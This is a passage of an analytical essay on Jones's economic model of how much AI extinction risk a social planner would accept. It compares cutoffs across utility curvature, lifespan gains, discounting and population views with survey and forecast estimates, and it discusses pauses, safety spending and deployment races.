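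If AI lowered the death rate by only a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 9.7%, about double the figure for faster growth alone. Ending ordinary death would raise it to 53%.

Two of Jones's assumptions raise the acceptable risk in these figures. The first is that death rates halve on the day AI is adopted, although new treatments take years to test and distribute. If the halving came thirty years later, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 19.9% instead of 29.0%. The second is that death rates would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine would have halved them after fifty years, the cutoff would be 19.8%.

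### Giving the future more weight

If AI doesn't lengthen lives and γ is above 1, the cutoff for a singularity approaches zero as the effective discount rate approaches zero, because extinction would destroy an almost endless future that ordinary growth would have made nearly as good as a singularity would. Jones compares this result with the argument for protecting future generations in William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

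Longer lives reverse the effect. The table shows how the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 changes as time preference minus the birth rate falls. Jones reports the figures for 1% and −0.45%, and the others follow from his formula.

| Time preference minus birth rate | Cutoff, deaths unchanged | Cutoff, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 0% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| −0.25% | 3.9% | 68.0% |
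| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

At 1%, the future without AI carries the same weight as 50 undiscounted years for today's population, and the future with AI carries the same weight as 67. At −0.45%, the effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the weights become 182 and 2,000 years. The same half-percentage-point fall in the death rate raises the weight of the future by a third in the first case and elevenfold in the second.

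At −0.5%, welfare would be infinite in the AI future but still finite in the status quo future, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones stops at −0.45% to keep both totals finite. The 91.2% figure therefore mainly reflects how close −0.45% is to the point where welfare in the AI future becomes infinite.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who prefers a pure time preference rate of zero, writes that disputes over economic benefits and existential risk almost always come down to this rate. At 1% a year, damage that starts in 500 years and lasts a billion years is less bad than one year of the same damage today. Jones's paper surprised Ord because it doesn't fit this pattern. When lives get longer, a low discount rate can justify a very large gamble.

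### Where the extra people come from

The result above 90% also depends on births. Jones keeps the birth rate constant as a share of the population. If births and deaths were both 1% a year before AI, halving the death rate would make the population grow by 0.5% a year forever. It would double in about 140 years and be twelve times as large after 500. Much of the benefit would go to people who would exist only because the population had grown.

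Jones argues that this growth isn't essential and gives another example. Suppose N people are born each year, each lives for LE years and gets utility u(c) in each of them, and the planner doesn't discount. Welfare in a typical year is then

W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c).

If the number of births stays fixed, doubling life expectancy doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner will accept a risk of up to 50% to achieve it. The example shows that longer lives can justify a large risk without endless population growth, but it doesn't support a figure above 90%.

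The next table compares populations the planner might include. It leaves out consumption growth, so only the length of life matters, and assumes births of 1% a year before AI. The columns give pure time preference alone, so the rates of 2% and 0.55% in the last row correspond to Jones's 1% and −0.45%.

| People included when AI halves the death rate | 2% | 1% | 0.55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 17% | 25% | 32% |
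| Also a fixed number of births each year | 17% | 25% | 32% |
| Also births that fall with deaths, so the population stays constant | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also births at 1% of a growing population | 25% | 50% | 91% |

The first two rows are identical because AI lengthens every life in the same proportion. Counting later generations multiplies welfare by the same factor with and without AI, so the factor cancels out. As time preference approaches zero, both rows approach Jones's 50%.

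The third row is harder to accept. If the number of people alive never changes, fewer deaths mean fewer births, and the planner sees no gain. One person living 200 years counts the same as two people living 100 years each in succession. With consumption growth included, the cutoff at γ = 2 would return to 4.9%. People alive today would object, since they would be the ones living longer, but the planner gives them no priority over the people who would have replaced them. Assuming a "future of constant size" can therefore raise the cutoff to 50% if it means constant births, or not at all if it means a constant population.

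Jones's 29.0% could cover only people now alive or a growing population that includes future people. His formula uses only the difference between the rate of time preference and the birth rate, and he sets that difference at 1%. If time preference is 1% and there are no births, the figure applies to people now alive. The formula gives the same result for a growing population with 2% time preference and a 1% birth rate. Without the future births, a planner with 2% time preference would accept a risk of only 21.6%.

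According to Houlden's summary of Jones's paper, a later version of the model avoids part of this problem by having the planner discount future generations at one rate while people discount the later years of their own lives at another. The cutoff is 25% in a special case where people discount their own lives at 1%, AI doubles lifespans from 100 to 200 years, and a singularity occurs. This matches the table's figure for people alive today, and it is a better guide than 91% to how much risk longer lives alone can justify.

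### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a much higher maximum acceptable risk without counting future people. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also include everyone who might be born. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day.

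His simplest model is an accept-or-refuse gamble like Jones's. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If the gamble succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Superintelligence raises life expectancy if

(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom calls his assumptions conservative, because superintelligence might also reduce accidents and other causes of death that don't depend on ageing.

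The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also considers improvements in the quality of life. Doubling it would raise the 33% limit to 67%, but under Jones's utility function at γ = 2, the best possible year is only a sixth better than an average American's year today, so quality could not double.

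Discounting future years at 3%, a medium rate in Bostrom's models of when to launch, lowers the limit for the accept-or-refuse gamble from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. It also makes age important. Someone with 60 years left would accept a risk of up to 34%, and someone with ten years left up to 76%. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people would therefore favour an earlier launch.

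He also questions the assumption that every extra year is worth as much as the last. He points out that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so he applies a curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics research, to quality-adjusted years of life. If the value of a life were proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, doubling it would justify a 40% risk of death instead of 50%, and extending it from 40 years to 1,400 would justify 93% instead of 97%. Extra years would still lose value much more slowly than extra consumption does at γ = 2.

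A stronger objection is that life beyond about 70 adds little, which, if true, would remove most of the benefit of a very long life. Bostrom replies that people may hold this view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful rejuvenation would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their remaining time even in poor health, but it can't show how much anyone would value another year at age 800.

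Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he doesn't claim that society should accept a 97% risk. His later models allow for waiting while safety improves. According to a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside, and it might never be done. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter defending the paper says the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible, more complex view.

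In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so under Bostrom's model he has more reason to gamble than a younger person. But he sees the race to build superintelligence as a threat to his own chances of reaching 65. The disagreement also depends on how large the risk is and what people gain by waiting, so a person-affecting view can't settle it.

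Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) gives a reason to worry about letting people who consider only themselves decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad human-level abilities. In his model, a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole. Selfish actors who value their own survival would accept more, because they will die within decades if nothing changes, while humanity could continue for much longer.

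### Future people and digital minds

Jones lets AI change the death rate but not the birth rate. harsimony finds this inconsistent, since an AI able to double lifespans could surely affect births too. The population might also include emulations (human minds running on computers) and AIs whose wellbeing matters morally. harsimony therefore lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year, which raises the acceptable risk from 30% in the original model to 52%.

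In this version, the acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth and eventually passes 100%, which is meaningless for a probability. Houlden finds a similar effect in the running-time model, where each percentage point of annual population growth offsets one percentage point of annual extinction risk. If AI raises the population by 1% a year and carries an annual extinction risk of less than 1%, the planner never has a reason to turn it off.

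Both results come from adding up wellbeing without diminishing returns to the number of people. Houlden notes that a planner who adds up wellbeing this way would repeatedly accept a 50% risk of extinction for a 50% chance of slightly more than doubling total welfare. After ten such gambles, the chance that anyone was still alive would be less than one in a thousand.

To make the planner more cautious, harsimony gives each additional person less weight than the one before. One version uses the logarithm of population and gives a cutoff of 36%. Another uses a more sharply curved function and gives 8%. The logarithmic version is seriously flawed because its result depends on the unit used to count people. harsimony sets today's population to 1 on the grounds that shifting a utility function makes no difference, but the logarithm of 1 is zero, so today's population has no more value than extinction.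 A planner who counts in billions would accept a 25% risk to double a population of 8 billion, while one who counts individual people would accept about 3%. The 36% is also unreliable because the printed formula gives more than 50% for harsimony's growth rates.

How counting future or digital people changes the cutoff depends on whether they could exist without the AI. In the case where welfare is 325 without AI and 458 with it, the cutoff is 29.0%. Adding a future population whose wellbeing is worth 10,000 raises it to 1 − 325/10,458 = 96.9% if only the AI path can produce these people, but lowers it to 1 − 10,325/10,458 = 1.3% if they would exist on either path. Someone who expects humanity to eventually settle other planets or create digital minds with or without this AI should therefore be much more cautious than Jones's planner. harsimony's 52% requires assuming instead that refusing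 the AI means permanently slower population growth.

Digital minds also make it harder to value extinction at zero. An AI that killed every human might have a good life, or create other minds that did. Counting those lives could put the value of extinction above zero and raise the cutoff or, if they involved great suffering, put it below zero and lower the cutoff. Jones avoids the question by counting only humans.

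### Whether extinction is worse than separate deaths

Many people disagree with the planner that a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. In its summary of Jones's lecture, Markus' Academy connects this equivalence with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing.

Total utilitarianism treats killing a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction only under certain assumptions about births. If the birth rate is a constant share of the population, killing a tenth of the people makes every later generation a tenth smaller. This removes 10% of all future wellbeing, which equals the expected loss from the extinction risk. The equivalence also holds if the planner counts only people now alive.

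A 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population if the population can recover. Suppose the same number of people are born each year whether or not a tenth of the population has just died. The deaths then take away only the remaining years of the people who died, while extinction also prevents every later birth. If time preference and the death rate are both 1% a year and wellbeing per year is constant, the 10% chance of extinction is twice as bad. At a time preference of 0.1%, it is eleven times as bad, and the ratio keeps growing as time preference falls towards zero.

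Growiec and Prettner (2025) also consider recovery through births in a separate paper on why people discount the future. They find that reproduction can partly or fully hedge against individual deaths, depending on how much people care about later generations. It can't hedge against human extinction, so extinction risk always belongs in the discount rate. Lower mortality and extinction risk are therefore in the same units for one person who wants to stay alive, but not necessarily for a family or a species.

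Another argument starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could, more generally, be the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his simplest model also implies that it would be acceptable to kill just under 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this deal horrifying, but it would leave survivors who could have descendants, whereas a 97% chance of extinction would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing therefore seems to have a reason to consider the gamble worse than a deal they already reject.

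A defender of the planner can answer that the two cases differ in other ways. Killing most of humanity on purpose is a different act from permitting a technology that might kill everyone. The certain deaths would also leave a few people with centuries of extra life and everyone else dead, and the survivors would grieve. Some people care about equality of outcomes as well as equality of chances, and would count this inequality against the certain deaths. But each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases.

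Even if extinction is twice as bad as the same expected number of separate deaths because it prevents later births, successful AI would also benefit those later generations. With a fixed number of births, counting future people increases the possible loss and the possible gain in the same proportion, so the maximum acceptable risk stays at 25% if AI halves mortality. A planner can therefore consider extinction much worse than separate deaths and still accept the same risk.

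The reply doesn't work for losses that successful AI would not make up for, such as the loss of a future population that would exist anyway, or a fixed loss that a planner might add for the end of human history. An added loss as large as total welfare with AI would lower the cutoff for halved mortality at γ = 2 from 29.0% to 14.5%. Lowering it to 4.9%, the cutoff for faster growth alone, would require an added loss about five times as large as total welfare with AI.

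## Comparing the cutoff with estimates of the real risk

To decide whether to take the gamble, a planner has to compare the cutoff with an estimate of the extinction risk. In his 2025 paper on AI safety spending, Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If AI brings 10% growth and leaves death rates unchanged, the planner would accept a 5% risk near γ = 1, where the cutoff is 35.0%, but refuse it at γ = 3, where the cutoff is 1.9%. At γ = 2, the gamble is worth 0.95 × 341.7 = 324.6, compared with 325 for the status quo path. The planner would refuse, but the risk exceeds the cutoff by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the effect of rounding v from 6.25 to 6. If AI also halved death rates, the planner would accept a 5% risk at all three values of γ.

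### What the surveys and forecasts asked

The 5% comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question, which asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in their peer-reviewed article on the survey that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

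AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion, since the mean rose by only about two points. Across all versions of the question, only just over half of respondents (51%) gave at least 10%, so a small shift in opinion could have moved the median from 5% to 10%.

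Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. The survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample. Some of those staff have publicly given high estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers a series of interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10% and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50%. These estimates are about extinction itself, but the interviewers found people through their own contacts and acknowledge that the sample is not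 representative. Selection can change the numbers a great deal. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%.

Forecasters give lower figures for extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the mean estimate on the prediction platform Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The second scenario is closer to Jones's gamble, because the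 AI in the first is a capable assistant that would be unlikely to raise growth to 10% a year.

The table compares these estimates with Jones's cutoffs for 10% growth and unchanged death rates, taking each number at face value.

| Estimate | Outcome | Risk | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 researcher survey, median | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | Accept | Almost a tie | Refuse |
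| 2024 researcher survey, median | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2024 researcher survey, mean | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 18.3% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Metaculus, the part from AI | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 3% | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

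At γ = 1.5, the newer survey median nearly equals the cutoff of 10.3%. Using the newer median instead of the older one therefore changes little for a planner with γ near 1 or 3, but it matters a good deal for values in between.

### Which probability belongs in the comparison

The δ in the decision rule is the probability that everyone dies because society adopts this particular AI, and none of these numbers is exactly that probability.

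The researcher surveys combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and people who had lost control of their future might still have lives worth living. The surveys don't report how likely each outcome is on its own, or how good life would be after disempowerment. Suppose a 5% estimate consists of a 2% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of disempowerment, and that a disempowered future is worth half as much as the status quo path. At γ = 2 the gamble is worth 0.95 × 341.7 + 0.03 × 162.5 = 329.5, compared with about 325 for the status quo, so the planner accepts it. If life after losing control is worth no more than death, the planner refuses.

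The Forecasting Research Institute's question also covers catastrophes that fall short of extinction. One that killed a tenth of humanity would count in full towards the 10% forecast, but Jones's planner would treat it as only a tenth as bad as extinction. This planner would multiply the probability by the average share of people killed, so if that share were half, the 10% forecast would be equivalent to a 5% extinction risk. A planner who thought extinction was much worse than the sum of the individual deaths would need the probability of extinction itself, which can't be much above 10% for anyone who gives that forecast.

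A cutoff of 4.9% is a limit on extinction risk, so it shouldn't be compared with estimates of broader AI harm. In the same survey, for example, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050.

An estimate for the whole century also includes the possibility that nobody builds such an AI. If the chance of building it were 50%, and Metaculus's 3% risk came entirely from the case where it is built, the risk given adoption would be 6%. At γ = 2, the planner would then refuse the AI instead of accepting it. Conversely, any danger from AI systems that society would use anyway exists whether or not the planner adopts the new one, so the planner should count only the risk that the new system adds.

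Timing matters too, because the planner accepts a higher risk if the danger comes later. If extinction came 25 years after adoption, the limit at γ = 2 would be 7.9%. The 2023 survey question has no deadline, so its 5% estimate could refer to a danger next year or one in the next century.

### Correcting for other dangers and disappointing AI

Jones assumes that a society without AI faces no other threat to its existence. Suppose instead that it faces a 2% chance of extinction from other causes, roughly what remains of the Metaculus estimate without AI's three points. If this risk comes at once, the status quo path is worth 0.98 × 325 = 318.5, and the cutoff at γ = 2 becomes

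1 − 318.5/341.7 = 6.8%.

The 6.8% is a limit on the total extinction risk after adoption. If AI removed the other dangers, for example by preventing pandemics, the AI itself could carry a risk of up to 6.8%. If the other dangers remained, they would reduce the value of both paths by 2%, and the limit on the AI's own risk would still be 4.9%. A high risk from other causes is therefore a reason to accept a more dangerous AI only if the AI reduces that risk.

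Spreading the 2% evenly over the years to 2100 lowers the corrected cutoff to about 5.9%, because later risk counts for less. The correction would be larger with Ord's estimates. He puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI contributing ten percentage points. If the remaining 6.7 points came at once, the cutoff would be 11.2%.

Jones also assumes that AI delivers 10% growth for certain if everyone survives. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it brings no extra growth and a 50% chance that it works as promised, with the same extinction risk either way. The average welfare of survivors is then 0.5 × 325 + 0.5 × 341.7 = 333.3, and the cutoff falls to

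1 − 325/333.3 = 2.5%.

This halves the acceptable risk because the planner still risks everything for half the expected gain. With both corrections, and assuming the AI removes the other dangers, the cutoff is just under 4.5%.

The second correction depends on whether a disappointing AI would still be dangerous. If only an AI powerful enough to raise growth could kill everyone, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% from a powerful AI. The overall limit would still be about 2.4%, because the AI has only a 50% chance of being powerful. Comparing the 2.4% limit with a survey estimate that already assumes a powerful AI would count that uncertainty twice.

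### What to do with an uncertain risk

The extinction risk is uncertain, but in a one-time choice the planner needs to know only the average risk, provided that the AI future is equally good whatever the risk turns out to be. A planner who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%, faces an average risk of 5.09%. That planner should make the same choice as someone who knows the risk is 5.09%, and at γ = 2 both should refuse.

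The median, which is the figure usually quoted from surveys, may be the wrong estimate of δ to compare with the cutoff. If each researcher's estimate in the 2023 survey were equally likely to be right, the correct δ would be the mean, 16.2%, which is more than three times the median. At γ = 1.5, the planner would accept the gamble at the median risk but refuse it at the mean.

The mean isn't clearly the better figure, though, since a few respondents who give 80% or 90% can raise it considerably, and they may know less than the others. Evidence might also resolve some of the disagreement among researchers. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports Field's (2025) finding that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent, partly because some are more familiar than others with arguments about AI safety. A planner would have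 to judge which camp has the better arguments before averaging their numbers. The median avoids this problem only by ignoring how high the highest estimates are, and those estimates are important in a gamble with everyone's lives.

### When waiting or paying for safety is better

If the risk is below the cutoff, adopting the AI now is better than never adopting it, but the planner may have better options than either.

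The baseline model gives a rough estimate of how much delay reduces the gain from AI growth. At γ = 2, the gain is 16.7 units of welfare if society adopts AI at once. Each year of waiting reduces it by about 4%, half because of discounting and half because ordinary growth provides part of the gain in the meantime, which leaves 11.2 units after ten years. The table shows what this means if the risk today is 4%.

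| Choice, γ = 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Never adopt | 325.0 |
| Adopt now at a 4% risk | 328.0 |
| Adopt in ten years, still at a 4% risk | 324.9 |
| Adopt in ten years at a 2% risk | 330.6 |

Waiting has no benefit if the risk stays the same, and by the tenth year society would do slightly better to refuse the gamble. But if safety research halves the risk in that time, waiting is better than either choice in Jones's gamble. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.12 percentage points, from 4% to 3.88%. If AI would also halve death rates, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.6 points, because people who die during the wait miss the benefit.

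Houlden's extension of Jones's running-time model adds pauses and ordinary growth. In Jones's version, a planner with almost logarithmic utility runs the AI for 37 years if it brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction. If consumption also grows by 2% a year when the AI is off, the planner stops after 15 years. At γ = 2 and a 2% discount rate, the same change can make it best never to run the AI. A first year of AI then adds eight percentage points of growth, which raises welfare by about 2 units, while a 1% risk of losing the status quo future lowers it by 3.25.

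Houlden then considers a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth, and assumes that the pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only when utility is not very curved and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future. In the other cases, the loss from delay outweighs the benefit of the added safety.

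When the planner can choose how long to pause, and each year of waiting cuts the annual risk by 10% or 20%, the original table shows pauses of several years in some cases and no pause when utility is more curved. The no-pause results are no longer reliable, because the corrected code from August 2025 gives pauses above zero in some cases. Houlden also warns that a pause makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety work.

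Gan's model estimates how much such work might achieve. In its scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. A lab can reduce this to 8% by devoting its computing power to safety first, then using any computing power that development doesn't need for more safety research. Doing so lowers the value of its services to customers over five years by 13%. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the result shows only what could happen under the model's assumptions.

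In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should spend to make AI safer. The model has a one-time extinction risk at the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the baseline. During that period, people divide their income between consumption and safety. With no spending on safety, the risk is 1%. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price. Spending reduces the other half with diminishing returns, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate 50% of that half. γ is 2, and the planner counts only people now alive.

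The best choice in this baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This much spending is worthwhile because Jones values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. Halving the initial risk lowers the best spending share to 8.3%, and assuming that only a fifth of the risk is removable lowers it to 5.9%. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises it to 29.5%.

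Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones runs ten million simulations. He draws the initial risk from a uniform distribution between 0% and 2% and varies the value of life, the length of the period and how effectively spending reduces the risk. Average optimal spending is 8.1% of GDP. The planner should spend at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations but nothing in 33.1%, because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, average optimal spending rises to 20.7%.

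These averages depend on distributions that Jones chose, and no data support the one for effectiveness. The case for some spending needs weaker assumptions. In the baseline gamble at γ = 2, giving up 5% of consumption for ten years lowers welfare by about 0.4 units, while cutting the risk of adopting AI at the end of that period by one percentage point raises welfare by 2.8 units. The gain would offset the loss if the spending lowered the risk by about 0.15 percentage points. The spending model also assumes a much lower risk than the survey medians, so a planner who believed the surveys would usually have more reason to spend.

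Society could also learn how dangerous the AI is before deciding. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that learns both by waiting and by gradually expanding the technology. In that model, the best guarantee against bad outcomes is a cap on the speed of expansion that changes as evidence arrives. Two planners with the same average risk can differ in how much they gain from learning. The planner who knows that the risk is 5.09% has nothing to learn, but the one who thinks it is either 0.1% or 50% could wait ten years to find out which, adopt the AI only if it is safe, and expect 334.8 units of welfare instead of 325.

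### Why a country or company may accept what the planner refuses

The people who decide whether to release an AI may not count everyone's gains and losses, as Jones's planner does. Suppose two countries each have a future worth 100 if neither deploys an AI. If one deploys first and everyone survives, its future is worth 120 and its rival's is worth 90. The total rises from 200 to 210, so a planner who counts both countries would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.8%.

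A country that counts only its own welfare compares 120 with the AI to 100 without it, and accepts an extinction risk of up to 16.7%, even if its rival would never build the AI. If the rival has a 50% chance of deploying an equally dangerous AI first, refusing no longer guarantees 100, and the limit rises to 33.3%. If the rival is certain to deploy, the country chooses between (1 − δ) × 120 and (1 − δ) × 90. Because the risk reduces both options by the same factor, the country should deploy at any δ below 100%.

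In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) finds a similar cancellation in a model where two players choose when to deploy AGI. The winner gets almost all of the prize, and a catastrophe costs each player the same amount, D, no matter who causes it. Because D affects the leader and the follower equally, it has no effect on when they deploy. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which they deploy despite a negative expected value. The region grows as D rises, because a higher D makes the expected value negative under more conditions without making the players more cautious.

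The total harm from a catastrophe in this model is 2D, and even a player who takes its own D into account deploys too early from the planner's point of view. Tan calculates that the suicide region would close once private liability reached 2D. No court could collect damages after extinction, as Tan acknowledges, but the same failures could also cause smaller disasters that a company would have to pay for, so the threat of liability could still deter it. Sharing the prize with the loser would reduce the incentive to be first. Jones raises the possibility of a tax on AI chips to fund safety research.

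The risk cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy and its AI is just as dangerous. If one side's restraint made the other more likely to wait, or gave both time to improve safety, the risk would matter again. Tan contrasts this result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players choose before the race begins whether to cooperate. In that model, cooperation is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. A large shared danger could therefore help prevent a race, even if it can't stop one that is under way.

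A company that deploys an AI despite a 10% risk of extinction might believe that γ is close to 1, count only its own gains, or expect a competitor to take the same risk anyway. Its decision alone is therefore poor evidence that the risk is below the planner's cutoff.

### A checklist for judging a cutoff

- **Model:** Is the figure a limit for a one-time gamble, a risk per year, or the total risk from the running-time model?
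- **Curvature:** What is γ, and does the decision change at 1.5 or 3?
- **Value of life:** What is v at today's consumption, and does it fit what people pay for safety?
- **Benefits:** How much faster would growth be, how likely is it, and does AI also lengthen lives? If so, whose lives count?
- **Refusal:** Does the alternative include ordinary growth and medical progress, other extinction risks, and rivals who might build the AI anyway?
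- **Risk estimate:** Does it refer to extinction caused by this adoption, over what period, and is it a mean or a median?
- **Other options:** Would waiting, learning or paying for safety be better than both accepting and refusing?
- **Decision-maker:** Does the calculation count everyone who would bear the risk, or only those who would profit?
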